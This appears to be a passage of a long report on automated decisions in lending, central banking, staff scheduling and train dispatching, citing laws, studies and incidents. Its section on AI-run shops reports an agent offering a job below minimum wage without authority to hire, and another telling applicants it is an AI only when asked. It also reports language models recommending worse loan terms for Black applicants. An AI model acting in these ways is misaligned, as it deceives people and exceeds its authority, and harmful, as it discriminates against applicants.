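A model made of hundreds of trees gives a score without reasons, so the lender has to calculate them. A common method uses *Shapley values*, which divide the gap between an applicant's predicted risk and a typical applicant's among the facts that caused it. Suppose the typical risk is 4%. A recent missed payment alone raises it to 6%, a high card balance alone raises it to 5%, and both together raise it to 9%. The missed payment adds 2 percentage points if the lender counts it first and 4 if it counts it second, for an average of 3. The card balance adds 1 or 3, for an average of 2. The averages add up to the 5-point gap, and the missed payment goes at the top of the letter because its share is larger.

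Applicants can't tell from these shares how much a change would help. Paying off the card would cut this applicant's predicted risk by 3 percentage points, from 9% to 6%, rather than by 2.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific main reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just say that the score was too low, and it must give specific reasons even if its model is complicated. But an applicant who accepts a loan at 12% hasn't been refused, so this duty doesn't require the lender to disclose it if a demand model raised the rate.

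The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. A company can make them if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, it generally has to let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score itself counts as such a decision when the lender draws strongly on it, and datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe* advises companies on that basis. A lender therefore can't always escape the rules by having an employee approve decisions that simply follow the score.

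In February 2025 the court also clarified what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh that claim.

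Hamburg's data protection commissioner enforced the duty that September by fining a financial company €492,000. The HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the commissioner's interim report, explains that software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. When they asked why, the company did not adequately explain the refusals. It accepted the fine, which the commissioner had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process. The fine was for the poor explanations, so it does not establish that the refusals were wrong.

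The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive addresses pricing more directly by requiring lenders to tell consumers when automated processing of personal data has personalised an offer. It also lets consumers ask for a human review of an automated credit assessment. Member states were due to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. The EU's AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

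### Who gains and who loses

A lender can check its model for predicting defaults by comparing predictions with results, although this takes a year or more. Checking for discrimination is harder because, outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so they have to estimate it from names and addresses.

Some harms arise only when several lenders make the same mistake. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse one good applicant in five. If their errors are independent, about one good applicant in 3,000 is refused by all five, but if they all use the same model, one in five is. The Bank of England warns that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misprice the same risk and could deprive some households of a service.

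Much of the evidence on learned credit models concerns US mortgages and race. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther predicted default on millions of mortgages with a conventional statistical model and a learned one, then simulated a market in which lenders used each. The learned model predicted better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from it. Slightly more people could get a loan overall, and the gap between groups in acceptance narrowed a little, but the gap in interest rates widened. Most of the change came from the model relating permitted facts to default more flexibly, and little came from it inferring a borrower's race.

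*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace, 2022) studied the mortgage rates that borrowers paid. For some of the loans, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, bore the default risk in exchange for a fee based on credit score and loan size relative to the home's value. When two of these borrowers fall in the same bracket for both, a difference in their rates can't reflect credit risk to the lender. Black and Latino borrowers still paid more, which cost them over $450 million a year across the loans in the study. On the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, the gap was about as large at online "fintech" lenders as at others. The 12% offer would produce this pattern if minority borrowers had fewer alternatives or compared fewer lenders.

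*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) examines refusals, using confidential applications and the recommendations of automated systems that did not take race into account. These systems approved minority applicants less often because those applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt. Risk factors in the data explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. Unobserved risk factors explained at least part of the remainder. This is good evidence that loan officers' bias causes only a small part of the gap, but the study does not address why credit scores differ.

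*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* compared minority applicants with otherwise identical white applicants at the same bank and even with the same loan officer. It found gaps in access to loans but almost none in cost. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the access gap was smaller and the cost gap slightly larger. Lenders that automate may differ in other ways, so automation may not be the cause, but both differences are in the same direction as in Fuster and colleagues' simulation. A check that counts only approvals would miss the larger cost gap.

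### Language models as loan officers

Language models can discriminate even when nobody trains them on a lender's past decisions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) gave several generations of models real mortgage applications and changed only the applicant's race, either stating it or signalling it through names and locations. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher rates than otherwise identical white applicants, especially on riskier loans. With GPT-4, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants for the same approval rate and 30 points higher for the same interest rate, according to Digital Insurance's *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*.

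Simple changes to the prompt reduced these gaps. When the models had no information about race, their recommendations correlated strongly with real lenders' decisions. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) had models set a rate twice for each simulated applicant, changing only the race label. The two rates differed more with a short prompt than with an expanded one.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a model approved mortgages equally often for applicants with typically Black and typically white names. The difference remained insignificant after controlling for income, loan size, location and the loan's size relative to the home's value. But the paper also reports a latent bias inside the model. If the model has that bias, equal approvals under one prompt are weak evidence of equal approvals under another. The result also doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem,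 because names are a subtler signal of race than an explicit label. All three studies are experiments, and none measured what happened to a bank's customers.

### Discrimination law after the 2026 US rule

A neutral rule has a *disparate impact* if it harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. Regulation B had recognised disparate-impact claims since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). In April 2026 the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), removed them from the regulation. NCLC opposes the change and is helping to fight it in court. The new text, quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, still forbids using neutral criteria as proxies for protected characteristics, but only if someone designed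 or applied them intending to favour or harm a group.

Suppose that most of the borrowers whom the learned system charges 12% in the example are Black, though nobody planned it. Under the old rule, the lender might have had to justify the practice and explain why it had not used a less harmful one. Under the new rule, a challenger has to prove intent to discriminate. An algorithm has no intent in the legal sense, so a court would have to examine the people who chose its inputs and kept using it.

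The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but its future is uncertain. Housing groups and two firms that test lending models for bias sued over it in May. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and that written arguments will continue until January 2027. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two other organisations filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts in October.

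Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Fourteen state attorneys general have reaffirmed their commitment to the disparate-impact standard, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026), while the Federal Trade Commission has abandoned it. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted its own disparate-impact standard for credit decisions.

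Massachusetts had already used its powers against a learned system in July 2025, when Earnest, a student-loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million. According to the state Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the state said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest also had a written rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, and it sent refusal notices with inaccurate reasons. It agreed to drop the college variable and the immigration rule.

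The college variable may well have helped to predict default. The objection was that using it meant judging applicants partly by what other students had done, which testing only its predictive accuracy would not have revealed. EU law still uses a standard closer to the old American one. Its Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers services available to the public and prohibits neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

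### Central-bank policy rates

Central banks set the short-term interest rate that influences what lenders charge and savers earn. Economists have long had written rules for setting it, such as John Taylor's from 1993, which puts the rate at 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5*y*, where π is inflation and *y* is how far output is above its normal level, both in per cent. With inflation at 4% and output 1% below normal, the rule gives 2 + 4 + 1 − 0.5 = 6.5%. The US Federal Reserve publishes the results of several such rules but does not have to follow them.

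Hinterlang and Tänzer, in *Optimal Monetary Policy Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), fitted a model of the US economy to data from 1987 to 2007 and trained a system in simulation to keep inflation and output near their targets. In one version, the learned policy reduced the central bank's loss, a weighted measure of how far it missed those targets, by over 43%. They assumed that the economy would have responded the same way whatever policy the central bank followed. But people base wages and prices partly on what they expect the central bank to do, so a new policy could change the relationships the system learned from.

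Central banks also use learned models to inform their decisions. Economists at the European Central Bank, for example, have built one that forecasts inflation and the range of likely errors. No central bank is publicly known to have delegated the rate decision itself to a machine. A bank that did so would have to state in advance how much unemployment it would accept for a given fall in inflation. Committee members now often disagree about this trade-off and settle it by a vote.

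## Staffing factories, warehouses and delivery fleets

A lender usually makes one decision about each applicant, but an employer's software can make a chain of decisions about the same worker every week. It forecasts the work, sets the headcount, assigns shifts, hands out tasks, sets target speeds, and finally scores people and disciplines those who fall short. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software to do all or part of this managerial work. Much of it follows written rules, and learning can enter at any link:

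| Link | Where learning can enter | What is often still a written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the work | A model predicts orders or customers for each hour from past sales, the season and the weather | Corrections for events that a planner knows about |
| Set headcount | A model estimates how uncertain the forecast is | The formula that weighs idle staff against missing staff |
| Assign shifts | A model predicts who will be absent or accept an extra shift | Rest periods, qualifications, and the search for the cheapest rota that respects them |
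| Hand out tasks | A model predicts travel times, or reinforcement learning chooses which courier gets which order | Limits on distance and load |
| Set target speeds | A model estimates how long a task should take from past workers' times | How far below the estimate a worker may fall |
| Score and discipline | A model flags unusual behaviour, such as suspected fraud | How many missed targets bring a warning |

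An error early in the chain can look like the fault of someone further along. If a warehouse forecasts 1,000 parcels, schedules ten packers and receives 1,300, managers may blame the late parcels on slow packers. A bad decision can also distort the next forecast, because a shop with too few staff, like the supermarket that ran out of milk, has no record of the customers it lost.

### How common the software is

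The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 ways of using software to manage workers, from allocating schedules to penalising poor performance. In the United States, 90% worked at firms that had adopted at least one, compared with 81% in France, 78% in both Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan. A firm counts as an adopter even if it uses only one simple tool, such as software that records working time, and the tool need not involve AI. The survey therefore doesn't show how much learned systems control.

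Software that instructs workers is more common than software that evaluates them, except in the United States, where about 90% of managers reported each kind. In the four European countries, 69% of managers reported the first kind and 35% the second. Across all six countries, 23% reported software for rewarding good work and 14% software for penalising poor work.

Among managers who used these tools, 60% thought their decisions had improved, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common concern, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Some 27% said they could not follow the software's logic, and the same share said it did not adequately protect workers' health. Nearly 90% of managers said their firms had some safeguard, such as guidelines or audits, so having a policy does not always make clear who is accountable for a mistake.

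### How many people to schedule

Suppose that a warehouse needs between 8 and 13 packers in a given hour. A packer with nothing to do costs $20 in wages, while each packer it lacks costs $60 in late parcels and overtime. One more packer saves $60 if there turns out to be work for that person and wastes $20 if there isn't. If *F* is the probability that the packers already on the rota are enough, adding another is worthwhile as long as

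60 × (1 − *F*) > 20 × *F*, or *F* < 60/80 = 0.75.

The best headcount is therefore the smallest one that covers demand at least 75% of the time. In this example it is 11:

| Packers | Chance that exactly this many are needed | Chance that this many are enough | Expected cost per hour of scheduling this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 10% | $138 |
| 9 | 20% | 30% | $86 |
| 10 | 25% | 55% | $50 |
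| 11 | 25% | 80% | $34 |
| 12 | 15% | 95% | $38 |
| 13 | 5% | 100% | $54 |

A learned model can produce the forecast, but people estimate the two costs. A manager who thought a missing hour cost only $20 would need to cover demand just half the time, and would schedule 10 packers based on the same forecast. A manager could easily estimate the cost this low at a warehouse where the remaining packers make up for a shortage by working faster, because few parcels would be late.

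An idle courier costs a delivery platform almost nothing if it pays per order. If an idle hour costs the platform zero, the formula gives 60/60, or 100%, so the platform does best with enough couriers for the busiest possible hour. The couriers bear the cost of waiting when there are fewer orders. In research by Human Rights Watch, platform workers in the United States and a dozen other countries described waiting for orders, unpaid, for 30% to 50% of their working hours.

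### Why the formula favours late decisions

If the warehouse posts its rota a week ahead, it schedules 11 packers and expects to lose $34 an hour. By the evening before, it may have enough orders to know whether the day will be light (8 to 10 packers needed) or busy (11 to 13). Scheduling 10 packers for a light day and 12 for a busy one cuts the expected loss to $16 an hour. If it waits until the shift starts, when it knows exactly how many packers it needs, it loses nothing.

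If a scheduling system's objective leaves out disruption to workers, its best plan is to fix shifts as late as possible. Waiting can't raise the company's expected cost as long as people will come when called, because any headcount it could have fixed earlier is still available later. Packers then have to keep their days free without knowing whether they will work or be paid, which makes it hard to arrange childcare or a second job. The system causes this by following its objective correctly, so the fault is in the objective.

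The company could add a charge of $25 for each hour of work that it adds or cancels the evening before. Cancelling an idle packer saves only $20, so it would no longer be worth the money, and the cheapest plan would be to post 11 packers a week ahead and leave the rota unchanged. But the system would still call people in on the morning of the shift, when it is clear that a missing packer will cost $60. To prevent this, the company would need a charge above $60 or a hard limit, such as a week's minimum notice.

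### Stable shifts at Gap

The formula also leaves out any benefit to the employer from predictable shifts. Gap, a US clothing chain, tested for such a benefit in 2015 and 2016, in an experiment that Joan Williams, Susan Lambert, Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues reported in 2018. All 28 stores in the experiment, in the San Francisco and Chicago areas, gave two weeks' notice of shifts and ended on-call shifts, for which workers learn only at the last moment whether to come in. In 19 stores chosen at random, managers also made shifts more regular from day to day and week to week, offered some part-time staff more dependable hours, and let staff swap shifts through an app.

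Over 35 weeks, median sales in those 19 stores rose by 7% relative to the others, and sales per hour of labour rose by about 5%. This is strong evidence that a formula that doesn't penalise disruption can be wrong even by the employer's own standard. The stores adopted several changes together, including extra staff at selected times, so the results don't show which change helped most. The benefit may be smaller in a warehouse, where an experienced packer can't persuade customers to order more.

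Head office caused much of the instability by making late changes to deliveries and promotions, and more accurate forecasts of customer demand would not have removed that part. Customers caused less of the instability than managers had supposed.

### Target speeds at an Amazon warehouse

A target based on past speeds can keep rising without anyone deciding to raise it. If a warehouse sets the target at the speed that 75% of its packers reached last month, a quarter of them would have missed it. If those packers speed up or leave, the 75% mark rises, and so does next month's target. A learned estimate of how long a task should take can have the same effect when engineers retrain it on the results of its own targets. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers whose jobs depend on speed also have a reason to neglect other things their employer wants, such as safe lifting.

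The best-known account of such targets is a letter that Amazon's lawyer wrote to the US labour board in 2018 about a former worker's complaint over his dismissal from a Baltimore warehouse. The letter, which The Verge published in 2019, described a system that tracked each worker's rate and automatically generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at the warehouse for low productivity in roughly a year.

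Amazon replied that no automatic system dismissed its employees, and told The Verge that supervisors could override the process and that struggling workers received coaching first. Both accounts may be accurate if supervisors could override the software but seldom did. Saying that the system treats everybody alike helps the company rebut a claim that it singled somebody out, while saying that a person was in charge answers public critics. How often supervisors overrode the software would be better evidence of how much authority it had than either account.

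### Automated discipline in delivery fleets

Delivery and ride-hailing platforms can cut off a worker's income by closing their account. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch campaigns for stronger rules, and platforms' own records of suspensions and reversals would be better evidence. Even a much lower error rate would matter to workers who lose their pay while they appeal.

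Software can also penalise workers without closing their accounts. Deliveroo's system in Italy used attendance as a proxy for reliability and gave riders who had missed work less access to future shifts. It had no way to tell whether they had been ill, on strike or simply hadn't bothered to come. A court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful. Simet and Bacciarelli also report drivers who accepted unsafe rides because refusing might have lowered their ratings.

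In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The fine came before the December deadline for the EU's new law on platform work, so the regulators must have relied on older law.

### The Platform Work Directive

The new law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers companies that organise work through apps or websites. It presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Most of its rules on algorithms also protect people who are genuinely self-employed. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) sets out what platforms have to do:

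| Right | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Information | Explain in writing which data its systems collect, which decisions they make or support, and how each factor affects the outcome |
| Explanation | Explain any automated decision on request, provide a named contact person, and give written reasons for a serious decision no later than the day it takes effect |
| Human review and the right to contest | Answer a request for review in writing within two weeks, and correct a decision that breached the worker's rights within two weeks or pay compensation |
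| No dismissal by algorithm | Have a person take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, or one that does equivalent harm |

Platforms must also have enough staff with the skill and authority to override the software, and may not punish them for doing so. Their systems may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collect data while they are off duty, or predict whether someone will join a union.

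The rule against automated dismissal is strongest at the final step, where it applies to a specific event. A courier whose orders halve after a software change receives no notice of suspension and may not know that anything has changed. The right to an explanation could help, and courts may have to decide when a fall in offers does "equivalent" harm. Requiring a person to decide helps only if that person actually considers the case.

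Workers' representatives have a right to be consulted before a platform introduces or substantially changes these systems. There is some evidence that consultation can improve a design. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment for the OECD at three German manufacturers. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of works councils (elected bodies that represent employees) then discussed the design.

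The groups agreed on a version that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. They were judging a simulation, so their agreement doesn't establish that output would hold up on a real production line. German works councils also have legal powers that many workers' representatives elsewhere lack. Still, consultation is a direct way to discover harms that the forecasting model leaves out, because workers know what a shift change at short notice does to their week.

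EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) by the Hungarian news site 444. 444 also reported that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and that a few already had laws covering parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft.

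About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. An EU directive binds governments, so couriers in most of the other countries generally can't enforce its new rights against a private company until national law changes. The directive also does little for the packer in the staffing example, because a warehouse that employs its own staff is not a platform. That packer has to rely on employment law and the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions.

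### Agents that run shops

A language-model agent can take over the whole chain and the rest of the business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests agents in real businesses, began testing this in 2025 with a small shop in Anthropic's office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told a Claude model to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

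Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of this to procedures that made the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. The chief executive may have been a hindrance. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

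After an employee reported thefts, the shopkeeper also offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed down when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire. Anthropic suspects that many such problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs had reached a similar view of its own agents in *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which found that none had made a meaningful profit despite regular human intervention.

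Andon Labs then let agents manage employees. In San Francisco it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a shop, Andon Market, which opened in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, because it expected the disclosure to deter good ones.

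Luna also managed the staff schedule, with mixed results. The day after the shop opened, it lost the schedule and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. It also scheduled too few people for a busy weekend and changed the plan after talking to the staff, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so Luna can't improve the shop's results by leaving them unpaid. When Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the pay.

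A second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened CVs, held phone interviews and made job offers by itself. It was less competent at purchasing. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until staff warned that they would probably explode. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

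In the summer of 2026, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs said that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. But the logs show that a staff member at Andon Labs steered the decision. Luna had written an attendance policy, lost track of it, and reviewed it only after the staff member prompted it. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*, which draws on reporting by TIME, adds that Luna first proposed a formal warning. The staff member then asked it to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", which Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, acknowledged was a leading question. Luna recommended dismissal only after that question, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

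The episode is weak evidence that agents will fire people on their own initiative, and better evidence that they respond to hints from their supervisors. It also complicates the idea of a human decision, because the software recommended what a manager seemed to want. The usual worry is the reverse, that a manager will approve whatever the software recommends. An employer could use such a recommendation to make its own choice look impartial.

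So far, Luna's failures as a manager have mostly been forgetfulness and leniency. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that one employee called his job the easiest he had ever had. The shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, and Petersson attributed part of the loss to Luna's management. He doubts that the leniency will last, because developers increasingly train models to pursue goals. If an agent pursued profit more single-mindedly, its goal would favor setting shifts at the last minute, as the staffing formula's does, unless its instructions penalized this or a hard limit prevented it.

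## Running trains, power grids and cooling plants

Because nobody can undo a train collision, railways divide the running of trains into three jobs, which they have automated to different degrees.

| Job | Typical decision | Usual method | Typical result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | When to accelerate, brake and stop | A person or written rules | A train overruns the platform |
| Protecting | Whether a train may enter the next stretch of track, and how fast | Written rules | Trains collide |
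| Dispatching | Which train goes first | People, with some advice from software | Passengers wait |

Trains on some lines have run automatically for decades. Washington's Metro trains could do so when the system opened in 1976, according to The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025). Written rules work well for driving a train because the program needs little more than the permitted speed, the distance to the platform and the strength of the brakes.

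Protection has two main parts. *Interlocking* keeps a signal at red unless the track beyond it is clear, the points are locked and no other train has a conflicting route. Automatic braking slows or stops a train that exceeds its permitted speed. Learned systems are mainly entering dispatching, where the number of options grows quickly with the number of trains. Ten trains that need the same track can use it in more than 3.6 million orders.

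### A planner that proposes and a layer that refuses

A railway can use a learned system without trusting it with passengers' lives if a separate safety program checks each decision. The learned planner proposes an action, such as sending the express first. The safety program compares the proposal with written safety rules and the current state of the track, and blocks anything unsafe. This check is a hard limit, like a cap on a trading system's positions. Engineers can verify the safety program separately and don't have to verify it again whenever they retrain the planner.

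The safety program can refuse only what its rules cover. Suppose a station with two tracks lies between two single-track stretches. A westbound train is approaching from the east when the planner sends two eastbound trains into the station, one after the other. Each enters an empty track, so each move is safe. But the westbound train can't enter the station and the eastbound trains can't leave it, so one of the three trains has to reverse.

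Refusing an action also helps only if doing nothing is safe. A stopped train is usually safe, but a power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. An overloaded line can fail while the safety program rejects one proposed action after another. The program can also approve a fatal action if its measurements are wrong.

### The Washington Metro collision of 2009

Many railways detect trains with *track circuits*, which send an electrical signal through the rails. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and stop the signal from reaching the receiver, so the equipment treats a missing signal as a train. A broken wire also interrupts the signal, which stops trains unnecessarily but does not endanger them. The system fails dangerously if the receiver picks up what looks like a valid signal while a train is there.

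That happened near Fort Totten station on 22 June 2009, according to *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. A faulty circuit module produced an electrical oscillation that imitated the normal signal. When train 214 entered that stretch of track, the control system stopped detecting it. The train stopped because it no longer received speed commands. Its driver, who was operating it manually, assumed he was waiting for the train in front to leave the station.

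Train 112 was following train 214 in automatic mode. At 4:56:41 p.m., train 112's permitted speed dropped from 55 miles per hour to zero. Thirty-nine seconds later it returned to 55, although train 214 was standing ahead. Train 112 accelerated and hit train 214 about 48 seconds after that. The system was still sending the 55 mph command at impact, according to Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed in. The driver and eight other people on train 112 died, and emergency services took 52 people to hospital.

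The automatic driving system had followed the commands it received. Progressive Railroading's *WMATA returns use of ATC on all Metrorail lines* (2025) notes that automatic operation was later found not to have caused the crash. The separate protection layer did not help, because it relied on the same faulty track circuit and had issued the wrong command. No learned system was involved, but a learned driving system that kept to the permitted speed would have faced the same danger. An independent way of detecting trains could have revealed the error.

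Metro had already had a warning in 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect stopped trains, which led to two near-collisions. According to records, this circuit had malfunctioned since at least 1988. Metro developed a better test afterward, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. The NTSB concluded that the test would have revealed the fault at Fort Totten if crews had used it after recent work on the track there. IEEE Spectrum's *US safety board determines DC metro crash was failure* adds that staff had come to see track-circuit alarms as minor problems that needed no action.

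Metro suspended automatic driving after the crash and did not resume it for 15 years. It returned on the Red Line on 9 December 2024 and on the Green and Yellow Lines on 23 May 2025, according to *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) by WMSC, the commission that oversees Metro's safety. The remaining lines followed on 15 June 2025, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025).

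Under the new operation, Red Line trains overran station platforms about 220 times between December 2024 and April 2025, compared with 144 overruns on the whole network in 2023. The GW Hatchet reports that a safety watchdog advised against extending automatic driving in April because of the overruns. Metro reported no safety issues and no trains passing red signals in automatic mode. Both accounts can be accurate, because a train can overrun a platform without entering track that another train occupies. As of June 2025, drivers took over in bad weather, when trains in both directions shared one track, and when people were working on the line.

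### Who waits at a single track

Even with perfect protection against collisions, the dispatcher must still decide which train goes first. Suppose an express with 400 passengers and a local train with 80 approach a single-track stretch from opposite ends, and either can safely go first. Holding the express for 3 minutes causes 400 × 3 = 1,200 passenger-minutes of delay, while holding the local for 5 minutes causes 80 × 5 = 400, so by this measure the local should wait.

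But if the delay makes 30 of the local's passengers miss an hourly connection, they arrive 60 minutes late and lose 30 × 60 = 1,800 passenger-minutes. The other 50 lose 250. Holding the local now causes a total loss of 2,050 passenger-minutes, so the express should wait. Fifteen missed connections would be enough to change which train should wait.

| Objective to minimise | Cost of holding the express | Cost of holding the local | Which train waits |
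|---|---|---|---|
| Total delay of trains, in minutes | 3 | 5 | Express |
| The same, with the express counted twice | 6 | 5 | Local |
| Passenger-minutes lost at the single track | 1,200 | 400 | Local |
| Passenger-minutes lost by the end of the journey | 1,200 | 2,050 | Express |
| Trains at least 5 minutes late | 0 | 1 | Express |

More training data can improve the estimate of how many people will miss the connection, but it can't determine which row the railway should use. The fourth row gives the fullest measure of what passengers lose, but under it busy trains would usually go first, so people on quiet lines could wait day after day. A railway that considered this unfair would also have to limit how often or how long the same service may wait.

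### Dispatching advice on German railways

Deutsche Bahn, the German state railway group, has built two dispatching tools with different objectives, described in its *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024). ADA-PMB serves the group's track company, DB InfraGO, and is meant to improve punctuality across the network. KI Dispo serves DB Regio, which runs regional trains, and is meant to improve punctuality for passengers.

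KI Dispo is trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator and suggests actions to dispatchers. Richta (2025), in *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, reports that control centres in Stuttgart and Munich use it. According to Deutsche Bahn figures given in RAILTARGET's *AI to Revolutionize Rail Operations in Germany*, the tool avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in a year on three suburban networks, or about 160 minutes a day. Munich's central line alone carries about 900 trains a day, so the average saving per train across the three networks was probably less than ten seconds. This average could still include some large savings on bad days.

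The track company chose a different method because the law requires it to treat competing train companies equally. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, argue that a mostly learned system would be too opaque to prove equal treatment. ADA-PMB therefore relies on mathematical optimisation. It takes a snapshot of the traffic, lists the routes and speeds open to each train, and searches for the combination with the least total delay at passenger stops, giving some trains priority. If it can't find an answer within 60 seconds that is provably within 10% of the best possible one, it gives no advice.

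Learning has a small role in this search. When ADA-PMB can't copy a train's speeds from its previous solution, a model trained on past solutions predicts likely speeds as hints. Good hints save time. The search can ignore hints, and every solution must still satisfy the safety and timetable constraints, so a bad hint can delay or prevent advice but can't make an invalid plan acceptable. Such hints improved performance by up to about 10%, according to *Automatische Dispositions-Assistenz auf Basis des Produktionsmodells Betrieb (ADA-PMB)* (Richta, 2025).

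If a dispatcher accepts a recommendation, it goes to a signaller, who checks that it is safe and can still reject it. Near Frankfurt, staff followed 7,183 recommendations about the order in which trains should join a line and did not follow 3,048. Richta, who leads the team behind the tool, estimates that trains gained about 100 seconds on average when staff followed this advice, though the effect varied greatly from place to place. But staff chose which advice to follow and may have followed it more often in easy cases, so withholding advice at random would give a better estimate.

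A March report by Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a German rail reliability group, gives a more cautious estimate of the gain, up to 100 seconds on local pilot lines. It said the track company still used AI for dispatching only in pilots. The plan was to have at least ten pilot lines during 2026 and begin a wider rollout in stages from early 2027, with Germany's Federal Network Agency monitoring it.

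### Flatland and Hong Kong's night repairs

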